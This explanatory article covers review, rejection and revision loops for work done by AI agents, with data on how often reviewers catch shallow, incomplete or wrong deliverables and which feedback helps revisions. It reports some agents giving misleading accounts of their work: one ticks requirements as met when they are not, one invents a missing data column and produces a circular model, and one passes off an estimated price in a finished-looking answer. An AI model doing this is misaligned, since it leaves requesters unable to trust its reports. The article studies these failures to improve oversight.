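# Review, rejection and revision as quality control for work done by AI agents

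## What a review and revision loop is and what it should catch

A review and revision loop is a method of quality control for commissioned work. The requester, the person or organisation that commissions the work, inspects it and decides whether to accept it. If it falls short, the requester returns it with reasons and then inspects the revised version. Newspaper editors and building inspectors have long worked this way. The worker can now also be an AI agent, a language model that plans, uses tools and completes work with little step-by-step direction. The deliverable is the finished item the agent hands in for review, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a translation or a code change.

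### The steps of the loop

Take an invented job. A bicycle maker is wondering whether to sell electric cargo bikes in Denmark, and it commissions a market report from an AI agent. In the brief, the company explains what the report is for and who will read it. It also writes down ten acceptance criteria, the conditions that the deliverable must meet. (Such a list is a rubric once someone uses it for grading.) The report must have:

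1. an estimate of last year's sales
2. a five-year forecast, with its assumptions
3. a table comparing the prices of the eight largest sellers
4. a section on regulation
5. a section on customers
6. a section on distribution
7. a source for every figure
8. figures that match their sources
9. evidence in the text for every conclusion
10. a recommendation that weighs at least one alternative to entering the market

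A reviewer can check the first seven criteria mostly by looking at the work. Criterion 8 requires opening the sources, and the last two require judgement.

The agent does its research and submits a report. A product manager at the company inspects it and can accept it, ask for changes and say why, or reject it for good (marketplaces attach their own payment rules to rejection for good). If the manager asks for changes, the agent revises the report and resubmits it. The manager then has to inspect the whole report again, because the agent can damage one section while repairing another. The loop ends when the manager accepts the report, rejects it for good, or reaches a limit on rounds or time.

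Airflow, an open-source program for running scheduled data jobs, follows the same plan. A reviewer can approve an agent's output, reject it or request changes. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, the default limit is five outputs. The reviewer can request changes to the first four, but requesting changes to the fifth makes the task fail. An optional time limit covers all the rounds together. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), which covers agents that design improvements to recommender systems, adds a limit for attempts that are making no progress. The system it describes delivers only the exact version that passed review. Any later edit needs another review, since otherwise a changed version could be delivered under the earlier approval.

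### Incomplete, shallow and wrong work

Work is incomplete when it lacks something the brief asked for, such as a price table in a report. The manager finds the gap in a minute by checking the report against the list, and can describe it in one line of feedback.

Now suppose the report has the table and every section, but the regulation section describes Danish rules as favourable without naming one. The only reason given for the forecast's assumption of 8% growth a year is that demand is rising. The recommendation could have been written without the rest of the report. This is shallow work, which has every requested part but too little research, analysis or checking behind it. A manager who only ticks off headings will accept it. Criterion 9 rules it out, but to apply it the manager has to check what supports each conclusion, which takes time and some knowledge of the market.

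A different report might be thorough and seriously analysed but give last year's sales as 48,000 bikes where the source has 84,000. Even a careful agent may swap two digits, and because the rest of the report is thorough, an attentive reader may miss the error unless the number looks odd or they open the source. Thinness is a separate problem, since a thin report may have every number right.

Whether a report is incomplete or shallow depends partly on the brief. If the company had asked for three named regulations with their dates, the thin regulation section would have failed as incomplete. A requester can therefore make some shallowness detectable with a checklist by specifying the evidence it wants, but not all of it, since an agent can name three regulations and still have nothing useful to say about them. If the company had left out criteria 9 and 10, the thin report could have met every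 stated condition, and anyone compiling statistics from those conditions would have counted it as adequate.

### Five rates

One report isn't enough to calculate a rate, so suppose the company orders the same report for 100 countries. The job and the numbers below are invented. "Rejects" covers both a request for changes and a final refusal.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass rate | Share of first submissions that meet the criteria | 40 of 100 reports: 40% |
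| Detection rate | Share of deficient submissions that the reviewer rejects | 36 of 60 deficient reports: 60% |
| False rejection rate | Share of adequate submissions that the reviewer rejects | 4 of 40 adequate reports: 10% |
| Repair rate | Share of rejected deficient submissions that a revision puts right | 27 of 36 reports: 75% |
| Break rate | Share of previously satisfied criteria that a revision makes worse | In one report, the agent adds the price table but drops the source for the sales estimate: 1 of 9 criteria, or 11% |

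*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured first-pass rates for nine models on 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The models could question a simulated client first, but could not revise their code after submitting it. The share of projects that passed every acceptance test ranged from 39% to 67% across the models, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest.

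The overall detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of defect. Suppose that 20 of the 60 deficient reports lack the table, 30 are thin and 10 contain a wrong figure, and that the manager sends back 20, 12 and 4 of them respectively. The overall rate is 60%, but it is 100% for reports without the table and 40% for each of the other two kinds. The company also can't calculate the detection rate from its records alone. It knows that it rejected 40 reports, and it can find the 4 needless rejections by rechecking those, but it can't identify the 24 deficient reports it accepted until someone checks the accepted reports again.

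Researchers often count repairs by criterion instead of by submission, and the two counts can differ widely. If a report fails three criteria and the revision fixes one, the repair rate is a third by criterion and zero by submission. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, count by criterion. Their "incorporation rate" is the share of initially failed criteria that a report meets after revision. Their "regression rate", called the break rate here, is the share of initially met criteria that it fails after revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), an earlier study of how agents revise reports, uses the same measures. Because the two rates have different denominators, a low break rate can cancel a high repair rate. If a report meets nine criteria out of ten, a revision that repairs the one it failed but breaks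 one of the other nine has a repair rate of 100% and a break rate of 11%, and the report still meets nine.

### Where the loop can fail

It can fail at inspection, when the manager accepts the thin report. No later step can then help, because there isn't one.

The loop can also fail because the feedback is vague. The manager senses that the report is thin, writes "needs more depth", and gets back a report that is twice as long but no deeper. *AstroReview* (2025), which describes agents that review and rewrite proposals for telescope time, reports a similar failure. When the reviewing agent didn't say exactly where a defect was, the writing agent tended to make haphazard edits. It often changed unrelated sections and sometimes altered correct text.

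A revision can also fail even when the feedback is precise. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 842 revisions by how they handled the feedback. The revising model had addressed none of the feedback in 22% of the revisions and all of it in 44%. Many of the revisions that addressed all of it still failed because the model had broken a requirement that its earlier attempt met.

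A requester who picks an agent for its first-pass rate learns little about how it will handle a rejection. Yen and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at each task, either as fresh tries or as revisions after feedback. Over 26 pairings of a model with a test, final success under the two arrangements correlated at 0.68, largely because both begin with the same first attempt. Once the researchers subtracted that first attempt, the correlation between the two gains fell to −0.08. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 26 pairings, but a strong link would probably have shown. Compared with fresh tries, feedback widened the gap between the best and worst models from 10.8 to 51.7 percentage points on one set of coding tasks and narrowed it from 33.3 to 6.7 points on a test of instruction-following.

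### Review, self-criticism and tests

Three kinds of checking have similar names, but evidence about one shouldn't be treated as evidence about the others. In requester review, someone other than the agent inspects the work on behalf of the person who requested it and decides whether the job is done. The requester may delegate the inspection to a second AI model, and it is still requester review as long as that model's verdict decides whether the job is done.

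In self-criticism, an agent rereads its own draft. It can do this before submitting anything, and it takes none of the requester's time. But the critic is also the author. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot identify information the model never had.

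Sabharwal and colleagues measured how much outside guidance helps agents revise research reports. When three models revised without it, their scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.4 points out of 100, even though the agents ran more web searches and consulted more sources than before. One round of outside guidance on the gaps in their research raised scores by 8 to 15 points. These results call for some caution because the models (GPT-4.1, its smaller sibling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) are well behind the best of late 2026. The guidance also came from a system that had seen the grading rubric, and few requesters know so exactly what they want.

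Automated tests are programs that check the deliverable against fixed conditions. They are easy to repeat, but they cover only what someone thought to include. For the cargo bike report, a script could confirm that the table exists and has eight rows and that every figure has a link, but not that the forecast makes sense. Tests suit software far better because a program's output, such as a refund amount, can be checked as right or wrong, which is why Li and colleagues could score whole projects with them.

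### What came before, in crowd work

Researchers first studied loops like this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people post small paid tasks for strangers. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a word processor that sent passages to these workers for shortening and proofreading. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. In one example of shallow work, a worker asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes inserted a single character.

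Bernstein and colleagues' remedy was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. In the Find stage, up to ten workers independently mark passages that need attention, and the software keeps any passage that at least a fifth of them marked. In the Fix stage, three to five workers each rewrite that passage and nothing else. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. They separated finding from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will choose the easiest error and leave the rest.

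Of 126 suggested shortenings, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify voters rejected 19 of those 37, a detection rate of 51%, and 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, a false rejection rate of 17%. The false rejection rate may overstate their mistakes, because they were also told to flag rewrites that changed the meaning. In a separate proofreading trial, workers found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of those 33, so 16 of the 20 errors that remained had never been found. Each of the other 4 was in a passage with another mistake, and the workers had corrected the more obvious one.

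Two years later Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested whether feedback improves such work. Workers on these platforms usually learned only whether the requester had accepted or rejected their work, often days later. In the experiment, run on a system called Shepherd, each worker wrote reviews of six products they owned. One group got no feedback, another assessed its own reviews against a ten-feature checklist, and an expert assessed the third group's reviews on the same checklist and gave them comments. The same expert, a member of the research team, rated all the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The ratings averaged 5.69 out of 9 with no feedback, 6.01 with the expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment.

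Both kinds of feedback worked better than none, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The number of checklist features present did not differ significantly between groups either, so the checklist poorly captured what the expert rewarded.

Workers with outside feedback revised 56.5% of their reviews, compared with 24.8% under self-assessment. Workers who assessed themselves still overrated their work, scoring their reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did. Of the 207 people who started, Dow and colleagues could analyse 105, only 20 of them in the self-assessment group. Dropout was highest in the groups that faced assessment, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from weak workers leaving.

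### Why results on people may not hold for agents

The gains in Shepherd appeared in workers' first drafts of later reviews, before any revision. To that extent, they reflect people learning from one task to the next, or quitting. An AI agent that starts each job afresh can't learn this way unless someone supplies the earlier feedback, and it doesn't get discouraged and quit.

Find-Fix-Verify has a different weak point. Agreement between its workers is useful evidence only if the workers differ from one another, and ten copies of one model may agree because they make the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, rebuilt Soylent's procedure with a language model in place of the crowd and had to vary the prompts to get varied answers. The model also proposed shortening phrases that did not occur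 in the text, and it altered quotations. The original design had no defence against these errors, so the researchers added fixed program checks to stop them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, had mixed success reproducing several crowd procedures with models, and noted that people and models are sensitive to different things in their instructions.

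Both studies used models now several generations old, and the invented phrases in particular may be much rarer today. The difference in speed has only become more useful. The rebuilt Soylent took under two minutes on average, while the crowd took between 44 minutes and about eight hours, so a requester can run many more checks on each deliverable than with a crowd.

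## Whether reviewers notice shallow or incomplete work

The manager can check some of the cargo bike criteria at a glance, but checking the others means repeating part of the agent's work. Opening the sources repeats only a little of it. To find out whether the agent searched hard enough, the manager has to search again, which is the job the company wanted to hand over.

Reviewers often stop before checking the details. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had to decide whether an agent had screened three CVs correctly. The folder held three CVs, the spreadsheet had three rows and one row said "fit", so the participant assumed the screening was correct. The participant said people treat bank statements the same way, trusting the summary without checking each entry.

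Missing material is hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes can spot an omission only by recognising what is absent. A list of required items lets reviewers check for everything on it, but it won't reveal the absence of something nobody thought to ask for, such as a section on winter sales.

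Review works much better when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain, but a company that commissions market research usually doesn't know what the research should find.

### Defects in the text and defects in the evidence

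*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested which defects people find when they review an agent's work without AI help. The 20 participants, all from one large technology company, were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. Each had half an hour to edit a plan for a data analysis and then criticise a finished notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The analysis was about which employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and whether its use correlates with time spent in meetings or on email.

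The researchers had planted eight defects. Five appeared in both the plan and the notebook, and the last three in the table appeared only in the notebook.

| Planted defect | Participants who raised it in either document, of 20 | Participants who raised it in the notebook, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis drops employees who never use Copilot | 14 | 5 |
| It measures adoption in only one way | 12 | 8 |
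| It groups employees only by organisation | 12 | 9 |
| It presents correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| It treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| The chart's scale makes near-zero correlations look very different | 3 | 3 |
| The code does not do what the text claims | 0 | 0 |
| The write-up never states that the correlations are near zero | 0 | 0 |

A careful reader can find the first five defects in the text itself, but finding the other three requires comparing the text or the chart with the code and the numbers. Participants had two chances to raise the first five, so the fairest comparison uses the notebook alone. There they raised the first five in 28 of 100 possible cases (28%) and the other three in 3 of 60 (5%).

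The last defect in the table is a clear example of shallow work. The correlations were about −0.005, so Copilot use had no relationship with meetings or email. The interpretation section explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never gave the result. The section had the right heading and read fluently, and none of the 20 participants objected.

Participants were better at noticing shallow analysis that was evident from the text. The notebook used one measure of adoption although the data included others, and it grouped employees by organisation although their seniority was also available. Twelve participants raised each point. So reviewers can notice shallow analysis, at least when the text describes the shortcut.

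These numbers probably understate what a practised reviewer with more time would find. Most participants were not data scientists, and some may have noticed defects without writing them down. The study also had no sound notebook for comparison, so it did not measure how often reviewers reject sound work.

The participants did no better with work they had commissioned themselves. Earlier in the session, they had spent 30 minutes using an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data had no column showing who had left, as stated in the brief. When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it invented the missing column from other columns and then predicted it from those same columns. The resulting model scores above 90% but has learned nothing about why people leave. Of the fifteen participants who got as far as training a model, eleven produced one with this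 flaw. None of the eleven noticed, although Ma and colleagues classed four of them as experts.

One designer checked for completeness by asking the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. The notebook scored full marks for completeness, but the model still had the flaw. Another participant had agents criticise each other's work, with the same outcome. Across the group, novices' notebooks scored about 15 percentage points higher than experts' for completeness and 9 points lower for validity. The difference in validity is too small to rely on in a group of this size, but a requester who ticked off the required parts would have preferred the novices' work.

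### When the brief is at fault

Wu and colleagues asked 20 people, all of whom use AI agents at least weekly, to review finished runs of four office tasks. Participants read a workplace scenario and the prompt given to the agent, watched a replay of the run, inspected the results, and then judged whether the agent had completed the task. The correct answer was always no, because the researchers had written and run several prompts for each task and picked runs that had gone wrong. The mistake was the agent's in two of the four runs and was in the prompt in the other two.

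In half of the 46 sessions, participants could also open a diagram of the steps the agent had taken, look at each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun steps. Participants reached the correct verdict in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram (30%) and in 15 of 23 with it (65%).

| Task | What went wrong | Source of the error | Correct verdicts without diagram | Correct verdicts with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
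| Screen CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as part of Europe | Agent | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | Prompt | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out the separate non-fiction list and the sorting by price | Prompt | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Record customer reviews | The agent added every review instead of only the new ones | Agent | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

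With the diagram, participants caught the prompt errors in 10 of 11 sessions and the agent errors in 5 of 12. Much of this difference is probably due to how visible the errors were in the diagram. In the book task, participants could see that the diagram had two branches where the scenario called for three, whereas a fictional town looks the same as a real one in a diagram. Four tasks are too few to show whether prompt errors are easier to find in general.

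A requester can be right to reject a result even when the agent isn't at fault. In the news task, the agent sent the irrelevant articles to the team's chat channel because the prompt told it to. The result was useless, but another agent given the same prompt would probably produce the same one. If the company records only "rejected", the case lowers the agent's first-pass rate just as a real mistake would.

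A review that compared the results with the prompt would also have missed the prompt errors, because in both tasks the agent had broadly done what the prompt asked. Participants could find the fault only by going back to the scenario, which described what the work was for. So before rejecting work, a requester should reread the brief and record whether the fault lay there.

Accuracy also varied with how participants reviewed. Those who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own approach, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

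### How often people reject sound work

Since every run in that study had an error, a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Measuring the false rejection rate requires including some sound work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that included some sound work, using an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology firm took part in each.

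In one experiment, participants judged answers with the help of three different summaries of what the agent had done. Depending on the summary, they correctly judged 39% to 65% of the wrong answers and 83% to 100% of the right ones. Overall, the detection rate was 52% and the false rejection rate was 8%. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks. The three summaries came with different questions, so their scores shouldn't be used to rank them.

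The other experiment compared an improved display with the agent's ordinary record of its actions. The new display listed the task's requirements with a mark beside each, set out the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web themselves. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that the gain came entirely from fewer false rejections, which fell from 2 of 24 with the ordinary record to none with the new display. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) in both cases. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence in it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The check marks may have contributed, because a requirement got one whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. A checklist that the agent fills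 in can't replace inspection, because it only describes the work.

In the first of these experiments, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the second, participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Like the manager with a thinly researched market report, one participant could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

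In an earlier study in the same series, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but the answer still looked finished. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three then arrived at the correct answer. The question was also underspecified, since ticket prices varied by day and Washington State residents paid less. In everyday use, some requesters will therefore discover what they wanted only when they see the result, and reject it.

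Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience review an AI grader's scores for 12 teaching videos. The researchers had replaced 26 of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. Reviewers disagreed with the wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

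Reviewers can be better at catching an obvious fabrication in their own field, though the evidence is a single case. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a check of 50 AI-drafted notes found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

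In these experiments, people wrongly accept work far more often than they wrongly reject it. Suppose the manager reviews the company's 100 reports, 60 of which are deficient, and rejects 52% of the deficient reports and 8% of the sound ones. The manager then accepts about 37 sound reports and 29 deficient ones, so 44% of the accepted reports are deficient.

Reviewers for medical journals also miss many errors. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a made-up paper full of deliberate errors to about 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. About 68% of them didn't realise that the results didn't support the conclusions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. The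 reviewers in both studies had expertise in the field and knew that their job was to find faults, so inexperience can't fully explain the low rates in the newer studies.

### What surveys of "workslop" can show

Most of the evidence on shallow AI work outside experiments comes from a survey by researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, who coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) dates the survey to August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports a sample of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% of whom had received workslop in the previous month. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time, and each incident takes up almost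 two hours of the recipient's time.

Another page from BetterUp gives the same 40% for a sample of 1,004, but more carefully says that these employees "believe" they have received workslop. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Among managers, 54% reported receiving it, compared with 38.5% of other employees.

The survey is good evidence that workslop is common and annoying. It doesn't measure how well people detect it, because respondents can only report the workslop they noticed. The 40% figure could come from a workforce that notices nearly all workslop or from one that misses most of it. Some respondents may also have mistaken a colleague's honest but dull memo for workslop.

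The figures for managers have the same weakness, because managers may receive more workslop or may be better at spotting it. BetterUp also applies the term to work that is bloated, confusing or "just plain wrong", so even a perfect count would include errors as well as shallow work.

### AI reviewers as first readers

A requester can also have a model read the deliverable first and list its problems. Model review is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue. The best evidence on how many problems models catch comes from tests on scientific papers with planted errors, which resemble long research reports.

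Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review services. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found nothing new, so a second review is more useful if it comes from a different model. One commercial service cost about $50 a paper and caught only 57 errors, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did.

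All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plan in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the favorable ones. Models, like people, evidently have trouble noticing what is missing, which is one more reason to give a reviewing model the acceptance criteria along with the deliverable.

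The instructions make a large difference too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve review systems on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers containing 357 planted errors. One system was Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch documents. When given a single sentence asking for a referee's report, it caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. With detailed instructions, it caught 61% and 73%. Logs of the astrophysics runs show that the agent read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but also wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers when given the detailed one.

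The reviewing model could have opened the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. A system that had to retrieve and read each cited paper caught 47%. Forced retrieval didn't help in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature. Someone who commissions a report on an obscure market should probably assume that the model's training didn't cover the sources, and require it to open them.

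AI reviewers also make incorrect comments, and someone has to sort them from the correct ones. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false, though comments on mathematics were much less reliable. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a comparable result for a checker of published AI research. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers, and the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. These percentages describe individual comments, so they are not false rejection rates. If a sound report receives 50 comments and 5 are false, whether it is accepted depends on what the requester does with them.

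Some AI reviewers do poorly even when a planted defect should stand out. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested review systems on contradictions that a model had written into papers. The systems struggled to find them, although human raters thought that 34% of the 50 they looked at didn't fit the surrounding text.

The better detection rates are well above those of Schroter's reviewers, but the errors and the papers were different, so the comparison isn't fair. Newer models may also do better, since these tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier. The more important limit is that Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out the questions a reviewer asks about shallow work: whether a paper's experiments were adequate, whether controls were missing, and whether the findings mattered. They did so because such questions rarely have an agreed answer.

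AI reviewers agree with human experts fairly well on average, but less well on the hard points. Ma and colleagues had a model grade their participants' notebooks, and two members of the team then checked its 160 scores and changed 15. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had graded the notebooks before seeing the model's scores. Most of their corrections concerned the circular prediction that the participants had also missed, and where the model's marks differed from the experts', the model's were usually higher. The score from Dong and colleagues' grader was as close to the experts' consensus as a typical expert's own score, but this is a low standard because the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

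The researchers in these studies didn't vary length or polish while holding the substance constant, so their results can't show how much AI reviewers reward either. The results do show that leniency depends on the model. Dong and colleagues' Gemini-based grader overrated the videos' visual qualities by 0.67 points out of five and their other qualities by 0.24. When the researchers substituted a GPT model, the average overrating almost disappeared. A requester should therefore test an AI reviewer on a few pieces of known quality before relying on it, especially if the developer trained the agent to win approval from a similar reviewer.

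An AI grader can help reviewers find defects they would have missed. In a study by Dong and colleagues, all 12 reviewers accepted a biology video's explanation that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, but the AI grader flagged it. The reviewers' average error, measured against reference scores, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the grader's scores and reasons. Part of this improvement may come from practice, since everyone scored the videos alone first and no comparison group scored them twice without AI. The reference scores also drew on the grader's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against reference scores based only on people's ratings.

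The same reviewers did not object to more than half of the grader's planted errors. It is therefore safest to have an AI reviewer list specific claims to check, with the place in the deliverable and the evidence for each, rather than give an overall score, which leaves the requester nothing to verify.

### Which detection rates exist

Human reviewers checking a mix of correct and incorrect work catch 44% to 54% of wrong answers and wrong scores, and wrongly reject 10% or less of the correct work. AI reviewers with good instructions catch roughly 60% to 80% of planted factual, numerical and logical errors in papers, but far fewer citation errors when they don't open the sources.

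There is less evidence on incomplete work. In the book task, where the scenario mentioned the missing list, people noticed the gap in 4 of 6 sessions without the diagram and in 5 of 5 with it. Nobody has a comparable figure for missing items that the requester didn't think to ask for, though the seven deletions that every AI reviewer missed suggest it would be low.

The only evidence on whether reviewers notice shallow work is a few cases from one study. In that study, 12 of 20 people objected to each of two shortcuts that the text described openly, but none objected to an interpretation that left out the result. None of these studies measured how often reviewers reject thorough work because they think it is shallow. The experiment on real freelance jobs didn't measure this either, because its criteria left out thoroughness.

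## What feedback has to say for a revision to succeed

Suppose the manager notices that the market report falls short. The quickest response is to reject it without giving reasons. The manager could also have the agent start over from the same brief, which needs no explanation either. Feedback takes time to write, so it is worth writing only if the revised report is better than a fresh attempt would be.

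To study revision, Yen and colleagues gave 16 models tasks from seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and compared two ways of using up to K attempts, usually five. Under Pass@K, the model gets the same prompt each time, without its earlier answers. Under Seq@K, it also gets its earlier answers and the feedback on each, and tries again until it passes or runs out of attempts. Both measure the share of tasks on which at least one attempt passes.

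The formula is the same for both:

(1/N) × Σᵢ E[ max( Vᵢ(Yᵢ,₁), …, Vᵢ(Yᵢ,K) ) ]

N is the number of tasks, Yᵢ,ₜ is the model's answer to task i on attempt t, and Vᵢ is 1 if that answer passes and 0 if it fails. The maximum is 1 if any attempt passes, and E averages over the randomness in the model's answers. Under Pass@K, the model writes each answer from the task prompt xᵢ alone, while under Seq@K it also sees the earlier answers and feedback.

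If each fresh attempt at a task passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 41% when p = 10% and K = 5. Under Seq@K, the probability can change from one attempt to the next, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), where pₜ is the probability that attempt t passes after all the earlier ones failed. If the first attempt has a 10% chance and feedback raises this to 30% for each later attempt, the chance of success within five attempts is 78%. If the model keeps resubmitting the same answer, the overall chance stays at 10%.

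Yen and colleagues used three types of feedback. The first was a bare notice that the model's attempt had failed. The second was the grader's output, either the failed tests or the verdict on each criterion. The third was a written critique from a model that either had or had not seen the grading rubric. The table leaves out the bare notices and gives the range across models.

| Benchmark | Task | Models | Passed within five fresh attempts | Passed within five attempts with feedback |
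|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Follow complex instructions | 7 | 50–83% | 93–100% |
| CLBench DKR | Apply specialist knowledge | 7 | 0–13% | 27–50% |
| CLBench RSA | Apply a system of rules | 3 | 0% | 30–70% |
| HealthBench | Answer hard health questions | 6 | 0–8% | 50–80% |
| ResearchRubrics | Carry out research tasks | 3 | 0–3% | 7–27% |
| MBPP Pro | Write Python functions | 4 | 45–64% | 67–99% |
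| HumanEval Pro | Write Python functions | 4 | 25–36% | 46–98% |

The feedback figures for the first five benchmarks are somewhat inflated, because each model's figure comes from the feedback setting that worked best for it on those same tasks. On the research tasks, which are the closest to the market report, an answer passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion and incurs no penalties. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 27% of them with feedback.

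### Naming what is missing

The specialist-knowledge tasks show most clearly which feedback works. In one task, the model reviews a podcast package for ethical and safety problems, and a grader checks the review against 18 criteria. Yen and colleagues ran five models on 30 such tasks under four conditions. They counted how many of the criteria failed on the first attempt were met by the best later attempt. The last column gives the corresponding break rate.

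| What the model received after a failure | Failed criteria repaired | Met criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| A notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| A critique by a model without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| A critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Revisions made after a bare "failed" did no better than fresh attempts. They did 2.1 points worse, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points worse to 5.8 points better. A requester who rejects work of this kind without naming what is missing is in effect asking the same agent for a fresh attempt. In practice the result may be worse than 34%, because the researchers used the rubric to pick each model's best later attempt, and the requester may have to rely on their own judgment.

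The critic who worked without the rubric read the answer and commented on it, but the revisions repaired no more than fresh attempts did. Even a long list of sensible comments may have little to do with what the requester wants. The bicycle company runs the same risk if it sends its report to an AI reviewer without the ten acceptance criteria and forwards the comments to the agent.

The conditions also differed in how the critics phrased their feedback. The critics without the rubric asked leading questions, but with the rubric, the critics for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 gave direct instructions, which may account for part of those two models' gains. The other three models got leading questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose with the rubric, from 44% to 75%, from 42% to 70% and from 31% to 72%.

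The critic doesn't have to be a better model than the author. Opus 4.7 met 77% of the criteria it had first failed after feedback from a critic that was also Opus 4.7 and could see the rubric.

A revision that fixes three quarters of the failed criteria still fails, because acceptance requires fixing all of them. Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate on these tasks, passing half of them within five attempts.

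### When "failed" is enough

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on code when it was told only that its previous attempt had failed than when it made fresh attempts. Each cell below gives the success rate within five attempts, first on MBPP Pro and then on HumanEval Pro.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Bare failure notice | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% / 35.8% | 80.7% / 61.7% | 98.5% / 97.5% |
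| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% / 25.0% | 62.2% / 33.3% | 97.8% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% / 34.2% | 58.5% / 37.5% | 77.0% / 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% / 32.5% | 48.1% / 32.5% | 67.4% / 45.8% |

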